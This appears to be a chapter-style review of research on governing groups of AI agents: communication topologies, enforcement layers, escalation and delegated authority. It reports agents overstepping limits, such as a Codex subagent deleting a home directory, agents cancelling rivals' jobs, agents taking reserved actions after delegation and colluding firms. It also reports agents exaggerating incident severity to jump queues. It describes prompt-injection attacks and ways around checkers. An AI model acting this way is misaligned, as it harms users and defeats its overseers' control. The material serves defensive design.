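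The consensus task required all the agents to agree. Only the fully connected arrangement achieved this consistently, and it took three rounds at every size. With 100 agents, it also used the fewest tokens, at 2.6 million compared with 5.7 million for the scale-free network, 8.3 million for the hierarchy and 10.7 million for the small-world network. It used somewhat more tokens per round than the small-world network, but that network ran for 15 rounds and still failed, so choosing an arrangement by messages per round alone would have been a mistake.

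A group of 100 agents may not need all 4,950 possible links to agree. Orogat and colleagues used the fully connected graph to simulate centralised communication, where agents interact through a common hub or environment. In their tests, an agent could see only what its neighbours sent, so it needed a link to every other agent to see everything. A real hub could collect a position from each agent and publish the full list, so that everyone could see every position with only 99 links. Orogat and colleagues acknowledge that a star network could make shared information visible to all, and leave such systems for future work.

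The result is therefore good evidence that agents need a view of the whole group to agree quickly, but weak evidence that each pair needs its own channel. If each agent sent a hub its position in 200 tokens and received a 200-token tally, the group would read about 40,000 tokens per round, compared with 1.98 million when every agent is connected to every other. The hub would then be a single point of failure, and its tally would need to be accurate.

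The failures on sparse graphs also have more to do with the agents than with the graphs. Orogat and colleagues set the maximum number of rounds at twice the longest path plus one, so information had time to cross the network and return. Under those conditions, ordinary programs can reach consensus by following a simple rule: each repeats the smallest value it has received so far. The language-model agents instead formed clusters that settled on different answers. Software that counts votes or enforces such a rule might let a sparse network agree, though Orogat and colleagues did not test this.

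The hierarchy's failure is a problem for a company organised as a tree only if its agents have to agree as equals. The tests used consistent prompts across all the graphs, so the agents at the top apparently had no special right to decide. A coordinator with that right could announce a decision.

On other tasks, full connection did not help. In the matching task, where agents had to pair off, the fully connected group of 50 scored 0.24 out of 1, while the scale-free network scored 0.68. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the fully connected group was limited to three rounds and the scale-free network to 11. When agents had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours, small-world and scale-free networks of 100 scored 0.98 and 0.97. The colouring task resembles a common problem in programming teams, where agents need to avoid working on the same file as their neighbours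 but do not need to know what distant teams are doing.

Orogat and colleagues recommend full or nearly full connection for any decision that involves the whole group, such as electing a single leader, but their own results do not support that example. Fully connected groups elected a leader only when they were very small, while Delaunay graphs, which connect agents to nearby neighbours on a map, succeeded at moderate and large sizes. Each setting had only one run, so some of the differences between graphs may be due to chance.

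### Which structure suits which task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks closer to ordinary work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent groups, agents worked alone and software joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised groups had an orchestrator that checked the workers' output. In all-to-all groups, agents debated until they reached a decision. Hybrid groups had an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers.

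Every arrangement had the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models:

| Arrangement | All six benchmarks | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Independent | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% | 44.4% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% | 50.6% |
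| All-to-all | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% | 49.4% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% | 51.1% |

All-to-all groups did best on average but beat a single agent by only about one percentage point. The type of task mattered much more. Every kind of group did far better than a single agent in financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while a second went through company filings and a third assessed the business.

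In the Minecraft tasks, every group did much worse than a single agent. To craft a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used tokens that the third could have used for the task.

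Groups also tended to add little when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. Software repair fits the pattern, since all four groups did slightly worse than a single agent. However, each model attempted only 20 problems per arrangement, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. If the threshold holds for newer models, which can do more alone, groups will help with fewer tasks.

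The fixed budget probably makes groups look worse than they would in practice. Three workers and an orchestrator had to share what a single agent had to itself. Companies often use groups because they are willing to spend more tokens to finish sooner or cover more material, whereas the tests show how best to spend a small fixed budget. The groups were also far smaller than the software company. Kim and colleagues went up to nine agents in a separate test, where one of Google's weaker models did best with seven.

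### Does a hub stop errors from spreading?

Kim and colleagues also report that, relative to a single agent, independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, all-to-all groups by 7.8, hybrids by 5.1 and centralised groups by 4.4. A hub therefore seems to remove most errors, and even all-to-all debate seems much better than no contact.

However, the factors are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues say groups failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent groups and within 3% of 1 for the other three kinds of group. In their statistical model, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success after they controlled for other measures of coordination.

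Theory still gives good reason to expect a checking hub to help. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) covers n agents that each do one part of a job and independently make an error with probability p. The job fails if any error survives. Without checking, it fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n times the failure rate of a single agent. If a hub catches each error with probability d, the chance that an error survives in any given part falls to p(1 − d).

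With ten workers and a 5% error rate, for example, the job fails 40% of the time without checking. A hub that catches three quarters of the errors (d = 0.75) reduces this to 12%. The benefit comes entirely from the checking, so a hub that only forwarded messages (d = 0) would leave the failure rate at 40%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, but these figures cannot measure the amplification that the theorem describes. The theorem limits amplification to the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' main tests used at most four agents, and both figures are higher than four.

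In their breakdown of errors, agents left out relevant context in 24.1% of cases in independent groups, 11.2% in all-to-all groups and 8.3% in centralised groups. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, were rare in centralised and all-to-all groups but reached 12.4% in hybrids, which had the most complicated communication rules. Agents in independent groups had no direct contact with each other, yet these groups performed worst on average. A company that cuts channels between agents to contain errors therefore also needs someone to compare the results.

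### Facts that agents keep to themselves

An open channel is useful only if agents send the right information through it. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a type of problem psychologists use to study groups of people. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that together showed the other option was better. The agents could discuss the choice before they voted.

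Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time. Choosing at random would have scored 50%. A single agent that knew all the facts was right nearly every time, so the decision itself was not difficult for the agents. Anthropic sees the same pattern in its agents as in human groups, where members often fail to mention what only they know or give up once a consensus forms.

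Adding channels could not have solved this problem, because the groups could already talk freely. The choice of model made a far larger difference than the choice of graph did in most of the tests above. The result also raises a concern about methods that select links by trust. DySCo increases trust in agents that agree with the majority, so an agent that alone holds the decisive fact would lose influence. Its bonus for disagreement works in the opposite direction, but Gou and Liu did not test it on this kind of problem.

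The single informed agent scored almost perfectly, so a simpler remedy may be to have each agent list the facts it holds on a form before any discussion starts, and send the form to one agent that decides. This requires only a star network, in which every other agent communicates only with the deciding agent. The form also makes it harder for an agent to leave out a fact merely because nobody else has mentioned it.

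## Where the rules are enforced

A company can enforce its rules about which interactions to permit by writing them into the agents' instructions, or by having the governance layer, which runs outside the model, check each proposed interaction. Instructions take little work to write and can express any rule that can be put into words, but models do not always follow them.

### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

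The effect of a written rule varies greatly between models. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of models that help respond to security incidents, added the same policy text to the prompts of two models. The share of runs with a violation fell from 54% to 47% for a GPT model but rose from 36% to 87% for a Claude model. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. A rule can be hard to follow because it depends on facts that are not available to the model.

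Software outside the model can look up such facts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents in simulated airline customer service. The booking system carried out any well-formed request, so an agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket without seeing an error. The researchers added four small programs, called gates, which read the current booking and rejected forbidden changes. With GPT-4o mini, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. With the newer GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers ran that test only once. The gates added little in a retail test where the shop's own software already blocked forbidden requests.

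Almost all of the improvement came from one gate, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so a badly written check can be wrong almost every time.

Outside checks also work for groups of agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studied five specialised agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before requesting drug-label data. In 15 runs that relied on prompts to enforce this rule, the agents made 40 unapproved requests. When the researchers' system, FORGE, checked every request, no unapproved request got through, and the group still reached the right answer in all 15 runs.

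Some rules are hard to enforce one action at a time because no single action breaks them. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. Many pairs divided the market between them. A written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. A system that looked for signs of collusion in the public market results and imposed penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The penalties made collusion less profitable without blocking any actions.

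These results fit the earlier finding that naming a coordinator in a prompt changes little. Instructions are still useful alongside outside checks, because an agent given the rules will probably make fewer proposals that the software has to refuse.

### One proposal at the enforcement point

An enforcement point is the place where the governance layer checks a proposal. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe the underlying idea as a separation between the actions a model proposes and the actions its host program authorises. The 100-agent software company's governance layer could handle each proposal p as follows:

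```
mediate(p):
    s = the identity that p's credentials prove
    if s is unknown:                             return refuse(p)
    if no link leads from s to p's receiver:     return refuse(p)
    if p is an order and s lacks the authority:  turn p into a request
    if s's role forbids p:                       return refuse(p)
    if s has no budget left:                     return refuse(p)
    if p's integrity label is too low for p
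       and no human has approved p:              return escalate(p)
    r = reserve(s, p's maximum cost)             # all or part of it
    if r is zero:                                return refuse(p)
    record(p, "allowed", r)
    c = carry_out(p, spending at most r)
    settle(r, c)                                 # gives back r - c
    record(p, "done", c)
```

Refusals and escalations also go into the record.

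Suppose that after the billing worker's warning, the platform lead orders one of its own workers to run the invoice tests, using up to 50,000 tokens. The layer identifies the lead by its credentials, such as a cryptographic key, and ignores any name in the text. The two agents have a link, the lead may instruct the worker, and the worker's role covers testing. The order carries the warning's low integrity label, which is enough for a test. The lead has only 30,000 tokens left, so the layer reserves those and lowers the order's limit to match. The tests use 22,000 tokens, and the other 8,000 return to the lead's budget. If the lead had proposed a production rollback on the same evidence, the layer would have sent the proposal to a human.

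The layer checks identity first because every other check depends on it. It turns an unauthorised order into a request before checking the role, so that the role check covers the version that will be sent. It makes any refusals before escalating to a human, so that nobody reviews a proposal that another rule forbids. It reserves tokens last because this makes them unavailable for other work, and a proposal waiting for a human could otherwise tie them up for hours.

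The reservation prevents two proposals from using the same tokens. Suppose a lead has 100,000 tokens and sends two orders at almost the same moment, each of which may use 80,000. If the layer only checks the balance and deducts the tokens after the work, both orders pass and the team may use 160,000. If it reserves 80,000 for one order, only 20,000 remain for the other. The layer must check the balance and reserve the tokens in a single step that no other proposal can interrupt.

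Settlement corrects the estimate. If the order with the 80,000-token reservation uses only 50,000, the lead gets 30,000 back. Without settlement, cautious estimates would use up the budget while many of its tokens were still unused. If the worker crashes without reporting how many tokens it used, the layer should keep the whole reservation until someone finds out.

### Checking every path

An enforcement point can stop only what passes through it. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this principle to agents, along with three classic criteria for the checking program. The program must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

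Complete mediation is difficult because agents can act in many ways. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect. A basic gateway, which inspects requests the agent sends to its tools over the network, reliably checks only one of these paths. Permission checks in the software that runs the agent cover five. Another five escape every check outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. For example, an agent may get permission to start a program, which then keeps running in the background and does things that nobody checked.

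A check in the kernel could cover at least 13 of the paths, but it has much less information about each action. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or session was responsible, so applying a rule about roles would be difficult.

Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions covering only four of the paths. Permission checks combined with a gateway caught all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, such as writing a file directly. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight but missed every tool call. Together, the two kinds of check would have missed only one action.

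*ActPlane* (2026) reports that its system detected 77.2% of violations, compared with 34–40% for three alternatives that worked at the level of prompts or tool calls. The test was meant to include indirect routes, which probably favours ActPlane, but the system still missed almost a quarter of the violations.

A system can check every action but interfere with only some. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation (observing and evaluating a step) from enforcement (blocking or changing it). Observing harmless steps is useful because later decisions may depend on them. For instance, whether an agent may email a customer could depend on which files it read an hour earlier.

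### Between the check and the action

A decision that was right when the layer made it can be wrong by the time the action happens. Security engineers call this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. Suppose a human approves the library rollback at ten o'clock and the platform lead carries it out at eleven. If another worker changes the invoicing code in between so that it needs the new library, the rollback will break that code. The layer should therefore repeat all the checks before an approved proposal is carried out, and the approval should apply only to the exact change and version of the code that the human saw.

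Reddy and colleagues narrow the gap by having their gates read the booking just before the change. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to stop a programming agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit, so any edit after a scan required another scan.

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) postpones uncertain decisions until just before an effect becomes irreversible. Suppose an agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would stop useful work. Kairos applies the change to a copy of the files and lets the agent continue. If the script then tries to send a private key to a stranger, the written policy blocks the transfer, and a separate language model that reviews the held changes can discard the script. Kairos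 decides immediately on actions that can't wait, such as fetching a web page the agent needs for its next step.

AgentDojo is a standard test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. With GPT-4.1, Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without protection. The tools were simulated, so these results do not test the real system's file and network controls.

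Holding changes back also reduces performance. On a set of more open-ended tasks with planted attacks, agents kept 90% of their usual performance when they had to work past one held action, but only 62% when they had to work past two or more, because later steps relied on things that had not yet happened. The loss could be larger in a collective, where other agents would also be waiting for the held work.

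### The Organizational Control Layer experiment

Shi and colleagues had AI sellers bargain with difficult buyers to test how much depends on what the software does after it catches a violation. Each seller opened at a price of 180 and was not supposed to go below 90. The buyer could pay at most 120, and the two had ten rounds to agree. Some buyers pleaded or threatened, while others tried to get bank details, sent fake system commands, would not say what they wanted or wasted time. The sellers ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Qwen 3.5.

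The seller's model wrote each intended action in a structured format. The layer checked the action against price limits, role permissions and privacy rules before the buyer saw it. In the general design, the layer can approve, revise, block or escalate an action, but in the experiment an escalation was an automatic rewrite, and no human took part.

The main comparison used GPT-5.4. Without the layer, the sellers committed 205 violations but still reached a deal in 94% of negotiations. With it, there were no violations, the share of permitted deals rose to 96%, and the average length of a negotiation fell from 5.4 rounds to 2.6.

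The sellers' average reward (their profit above the minimum price, minus a small charge for each round) fell from 27.0 to 18.4. Shi and colleagues say rule-breaking had inflated the earlier figure. Another likely reason is that an offer raised to exactly the minimum price leaves no profit. A buyer who realized this could hold out for the minimum every time, but the researchers did not test such a buyer.

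They also ran a separate comparison of six kinds of control on the same 50 buyers:

| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Deals within the rules | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Policy reminder in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Outside check on the minimum price | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Outside checks that only block | 0% | 62% | 8.4 |
| The layer without rewriting | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
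| The full layer | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

The prompt reminder did not help. The difference between 94% and 98% is only two negotiations. Blocking alone stopped the violations, but the sellers often failed to find an acceptable offer. Rewriting accounts for most of the advantage in permitted deals.

Shi and colleagues also compared the layer with ToolGuard, which turns policy documents into checking code. Both systems stopped every violation, but negotiations ended in a permitted deal 60% of the time with ToolGuard and 100% of the time with the layer. ToolGuard blocked 71 of the 74 proposals its sellers made, and the test allowed only one retry after each refusal, so the researchers do not claim that ToolGuard is inherently worse.

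Rewriting may not have the same benefit in less structured work, since a bad change to a program may have no safe version. Shi and colleagues also warn that the checks, which looked for explicit violations, may miss more indirect wording.

### Delays, outages and refusals

Checks against fixed rules are fast. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds, though from only nine test cases. With 32 agents running at once, the median delay agents experienced with FORGE was 0.72 milliseconds. Kairos adds about two milliseconds to each file operation. Such figures can leave a lot out, as in *Bounded Agents*, where the timing excludes network trips, fetching rules from another machine and writing the record. A check that consults a language model takes as long as the model does, which *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes as too slow for every tool call.

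One central checker could probably keep up with the software company's 100 agents. FORGE handled about 24,000 decisions per second when the researchers replayed recorded requests. If each agent proposed ten actions per second, together they would use about 4% of that capacity.

Outages are a more serious problem. A checker that fails 0.1% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and during those hours all 100 agents must either stop or work unchecked. The airline gates let an action through if the gate crashes. In Kairos, a failed call to the reviewing model counts as a refusal. Refusing is the better default for anything harmful, since an attacker could otherwise get an action through by crashing the checker, but it means that a fault in the checker stops every agent.

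Running several copies of the checker protects against outages but makes budgets harder to enforce. If three copies each show that a team has 100,000 tokens left, and each approves an 80,000-token job, the team can spend 240,000. The copies could check with one another before every reservation, but this adds delay and fails when they lose contact. Alternatively, each copy could hold a third of the budget. The team could then never overspend, but a copy would have to obtain tokens from the others before approving an 80,000-token job. Minsky and Ungureanu's design avoids this problem because a single controller keeps each agent's budget.

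Refusals usually add more time than the checks do. The drug-safety group took 67 seconds per run with FORGE and 59 without it, mainly because agents had to respond to refusals and try again. Strict rules can also prevent agents from finishing a task. When Kairos refused everything that its written policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 85.1% when the reviewing model could release held actions.

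Palumbo and colleagues measured the same trade-off with GPT-4o. When the only defence was to repeat the user's request in the prompt, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding a policy that checked where the details of each action came from cut successful attacks to 0.9% and completed tasks to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which barred consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, cut successful attacks only slightly further, to 0.6%, but cut completed tasks to 33.2%.

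### Escalations and the people who answer them

Escalation avoids some bad refusals, but it needs human reviewers. If each of the 100 agents sends 20 messages per hour and the layer escalates 1% of them, there are 20 messages to review every hour. At five minutes each, one reviewer can handle only 12, so the backlog would grow by eight an hour and reach 64 by the end of an eight-hour day.

Two reviewers could barely keep up. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 11 minutes before a review starts. A third reviewer would cut the wait to about one minute. If the agents also work through the 16 hours when the office is closed, 320 cases will be waiting in the morning, which is almost 27 hours of work. The communication graph also affects the number of reviews. If every agent sent one message per hour to every other agent, the company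 would have 99 reviews per hour and need at least nine reviewers.

Reviewers under this kind of pressure will probably start approving cases without reading them properly, and the record will still show human approval. The company therefore has to choose carefully what it escalates. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives some example rules. One blocks agents from reading credential files, which needs no human judgement. Another escalates payments above a threshold, which should be rare enough to review. A third escalates searches containing financial keywords, which could include most searches by the software company's billing team.

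A language model can also act as the first reviewer. In Kairos, the reviewing model can decide only cases that the written policy leaves open, and it can never overturn the policy's refusals. The model must read untrusted material to judge a case, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. When attackers repeatedly rewrote their planted instructions to get past the system, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. If such a model settled 90% of the software company's escalations, humans would review the remaining two cases per hour, and the company could reserve their time for actions that are hard to undo.

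## Authority: who may instruct and delegate to whom

To turn an unauthorised order into a request, an enforcement point needs a record of which agents may give orders to which others. This record is the authority graph. In the software company, it consists of the 99 lines of command running down from the coordinator.

### When messages turn into commands

Authority can pass through an intermediary. The coordinator cannot instruct a worker directly, but it can instruct the worker's lead, which can instruct the worker. If indirect authority is included, the coordinator has authority over 99 agents and each of the nine leads has authority over ten, which makes 189 pairs of superior and subordinate.

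Messages travel much further, because workers also report to their leads and leads to the coordinator. Any agent can reach any other through a chain of messages, so there are 9,900 possible pairs of sender and final recipient. If every agent treated forwarded messages as orders, any worker could give orders to every other agent.

Suppose the billing worker writes "roll back the date library" to the platform lead, which forwards the sentence to one of its own workers. The order passes the authority check because the lead may instruct that worker. In effect, the billing worker has used the lead's authority to direct a team over which it has none. The lead is entitled to give the order if it has considered the request and decided on a rollback, but the enforcement point cannot distinguish that case from one where the lead merely forwarded the message.

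Bucci and Lu distinguish advice from execution in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry body that develops digital identity standards. A system that analyses or recommends may influence a decision, but it exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something. On this view, the billing worker gave advice and the platform lead is responsible for the order. To show this later, the company needs a record of where the request came from and whose authority the lead used.

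### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An agent that acts on other agents' requests is especially dangerous if it has powers its current task does not need. Ambient authority is power an agent can use because of where it runs, whatever its task.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example of a program using its own authority on behalf of a user who lacks it. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the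 compiler's permission.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. *The Confused Deputy* notes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the compiler received the licence. Finding the fault would have required checking every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The same thing could happen in the software company. Suppose the platform lead runs tests for other teams and saves each report to whichever file the requester names. The lead can write to any file in the platform repository, including the production settings. If a billing worker names the settings file, the lead overwrites it with the report. Every check passes, because the worker may request tests and the lead may write to the file.

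The company can require the worker to send its own permission to write to the file along with the request. The worker has no such permission for the settings file, so the request fails. This is safer than telling the lead to watch out for sensitive files, because the lead would have to recognise all of them.

Ambient authority also causes accidental damage. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

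### Does an agent use power it should leave alone?

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) measured how often agents use permissions that go beyond their assignment. Two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release on a shared build system. Each agent's instructions covered only its own release, but its permissions also let it cancel the other's jobs. In some runs the agents competed, so harming the other raised an agent's own reward.

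Whether agents interfered with each other's jobs depended most on how the software presented their options. When the list of possible actions included the other agent's jobs and stated what interfering would achieve, competing agents interfered in all 52 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 48 with DeepSeek V3.2 and in 18 with GLM-5. When the list left those jobs out, none of the three models interfered in any run, although the tool for doing so was still available.

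Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. But they mostly said that interference would be harmful or unfair, and rarely that the jobs were outside their assignment. A model that refrains to avoid harm or unfairness might still overstep its authority when it expects to do good.

In a second environment, where agents competed to resolve security incidents, Kanchi added a program that blocked any action on an incident assigned to the other agent. Interference fell from 27 of 40 runs to none with Sonnet 4.5, and from 24 to none with DeepSeek, as the program's design guaranteed. The design did not guarantee that the other agent would meet its deadlines, but the number of runs in which it missed a deadline it could have met also fell to none, from 15 with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek.

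Agents occasionally exaggerated the severity of their own incidents to jump the queue. The program could not stop this because it was within their authority. An authority rule limits what an agent may act on, so catching a false report requires a separate check.

### Attenuation

Attenuation reduces unneeded power at each handover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that recent proposals agree on this principle, but calls it an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus. It is still unclear how to describe a task's scope precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for users to understand.

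*Bounded Agents* gives an exact rule for calculating the authority of each agent in a chain. If p_0 is the human who starts the task and p_i is the agent after i handovers, then

S(p_i) = S(p_(i−1)) ⊓ S_role(p_i).

Here S(p_i) is the agent's scope, S(p_(i−1)) is its delegator's scope and S_role(p_i) is what its own role allows. A scope lists permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with forbidden combinations of actions. The symbol ⊓ means that an agent may use only what both scopes permit and must avoid any combination of actions that either forbids.

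Suppose a release manager at the software company asks the agents to find out why the date library breaks invoicing. The manager allows them to ask the library's developers questions on a public forum, but forbids editing code and posting in the same session, so that nobody publishes an unfinished fix. The scopes then develop as follows, leaving out the classes of data:

| Recipient | Its role allows | It receives |
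|---|---|---|
| Release manager (p_0) | | Billing code, platform code and test system; read, edit, test and post |
| Coordinator (p_1) | All code, test system and production; read, edit, test, post and deploy | Billing code, platform code and test system; read, edit, test and post |
| Platform lead (p_2) | Platform code, test system and production; read, edit, test, post and deploy | Platform code and test system; read, edit, test and post |
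| Platform worker (p_3) | All code and test system; read, test and post | Platform code and test system; read, test and post |

The coordinator's role allows deployment, but the release manager did not grant that power for this task, so no agent in the chain has it. The worker's role would let it read billing code, but its lead lacks that access and so cannot pass it on. Suppose the lead's role also forbids testing and posting in the same session, because test results could reveal an unrepaired fault. The worker inherits this restriction, so it may test or post in a given session, but not both.

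The coordinator receives all the authority the manager had for this task, so authority need not shrink at every handover, but it cannot grow. *Bounded Agents* proves that an agent can never affect a resource that its delegator could not, provided that what the chain has already spent also counts against the agent's budget. An attacker who takes over the worker therefore gains no authority beyond the lead's.

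*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows how letting agents delegate only the powers they hold can stop an attack that no agent recognises. In its example, several agents handle citizens' complaints to an Indian government office, and an attachment contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent requests payment powers for the next agent but has none itself, so the handover grants only the power to update the complaint's status. The system records the request for a power that no agent in the chain held, which is a strong sign that the instruction came from outside.

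The overlap between two scopes can still be much wider than the task. For example, a worker asked only to run one test might also receive permission to post on the forum. *Bounded Agents* therefore adds an intent check that compares each action with a task description that the initiator writes before the session starts.

### How well does the rule work?

*Bounded Agents* tested the full system on 99 scripted chains of two to eight handovers. The system allowed all 23 requests it should have allowed and refused the other 76. The largest tests used standard collections of attacks on a single agent and its tools.

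One of these collections, InjecAgent, includes 544 attacks that try to steal data. The system blocked all of them because each required a forbidden combination of actions, such as reading private data and sending a message outside. When the researcher removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded. InjecAgent also includes 510 attacks that do direct harm, and 60.4% of those succeeded even with the full list because they needed only one permitted action.

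Another test used AgentDojo and inserted the attacker's action as though the agent had chosen it, so the results did not depend on whether a model could resist manipulation. Without protection, 75–100% of attempts to steal data or money succeeded, depending on the type of attack, and with protection none did. The intent check reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that altered things such as calendar entries from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task.

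This protection lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks under attack by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve such actions.

These results are good evidence for the forbidden combinations and fairly good evidence for the intent check. They provide little evidence for attenuation, because a single agent has no other agent to delegate to. The support for attenuation comes from the proof and the 99 scripted chains, which the system's own designer wrote. An attacker can get around the forbidden combinations by reading data in one session and sending it in another, since the system starts a new history for each session.

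### An eight-hop model

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a simple model to estimate how much attenuation is worth. At each of k handovers, or hops, the request asks for more authority than the delegator has with probability ε, perhaps because of a misread goal or a planted instruction. If agents have ambient authority, the probability that the final action is outside the original authority is

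1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The book assumes that ε, the probability of an excessive request at each hop, is 8%. The probability of at least one excessive request over eight hops is then 1 − 0.92^8, or 48.7%. If attenuation catches 95% of excessive requests, the probability that one gets through falls to 0.4% at each hop and to 1 − 0.996^8, or 3.16%, over all eight. A check just before the final action that catches 90% of the remaining cases lowers this to 0.32%.

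The book gets the last figure, 0.32%, by applying the 90% check only once, at the end. A third per-hop rate, of 0.04%, would give the same figure after rounding. Where the check happens matters for other designs, because a check at every hop can stop a bad request before any other agent works on it.

In the model, agents can also drift, meaning that they gradually reinterpret the task without asking for more authority. Drift affects 34% of eight-hop tasks, which implies about 5% per hop, and none of the authority checks reduces it. If drift and excessive authority are independent, 66% of eight-hop tasks go wrong in at least one of these ways without the checks, and 34% do with them.

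All of these figures are calculated from assumed rates, which the book calls illustrative, rather than measured. The book's simulation of 20,000 tasks for each chain length gave nearly the same results, but this only confirms the arithmetic. If ε were 1%, ambient authority would produce an out-of-scope action in 7.7% of eight-hop tasks instead of almost half. Most tasks in the software company would take three hops rather than eight, from a human to the coordinator, then to a lead, then to a worker. With the book's rates, the probabilities would then be 22.1%, 1.2% and 0.12%.

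Drift in an agent's behaviour is hard to catch because each action can be legitimate by itself. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that behaviour can change a great deal without triggering a rule about individual actions. In its 300-step simulation, safe reads fell from 36% to 16% of actions and moderately risky writes rose from 14% to 32%. The agent broke no rules, but it had no forbidden actions to choose from.

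### What happens in real handovers

Xu and colleagues measured unauthorised actions in groups of real agents. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asked for preparation but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might be asked to draft a referral letter but not to fax it until the user approved. The agents had the tools for the reserved actions throughout, and there were no attackers.

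On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and groups of equal peers did so in 0.7%. In hierarchies, the rate was 2.7% with one level of delegation, 11.7% with two and 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed more tasks (97.1%) than peer groups did (86.1%).

As the eight-hop model predicts, the risk grew with the length of the chain, but a constant rate of 2.7% per level would give only 7.9% at three levels. Restrictions were also lost unevenly, with more than 70% of the losses at the first handover, when an agent restated the user's request and weakened or omitted a restriction. Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies mainly give agents more opportunities to act after the restriction has disappeared. The test cannot isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper hierarchies also had more agents and handovers.

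The rate of reserved actions also depends on which models fill which positions. When GPT-5.6 Sol served as both lead and workers, hierarchies took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks, even though Sol as lead often omitted the user's restrictions. When Sol led workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate rose to 24.9%. The Sol workers had apparently been cautious enough to make up for their lead's omissions. Many companies will want a strong coordinator and cheap workers, so testing only the coordinator's model would give them false confidence.

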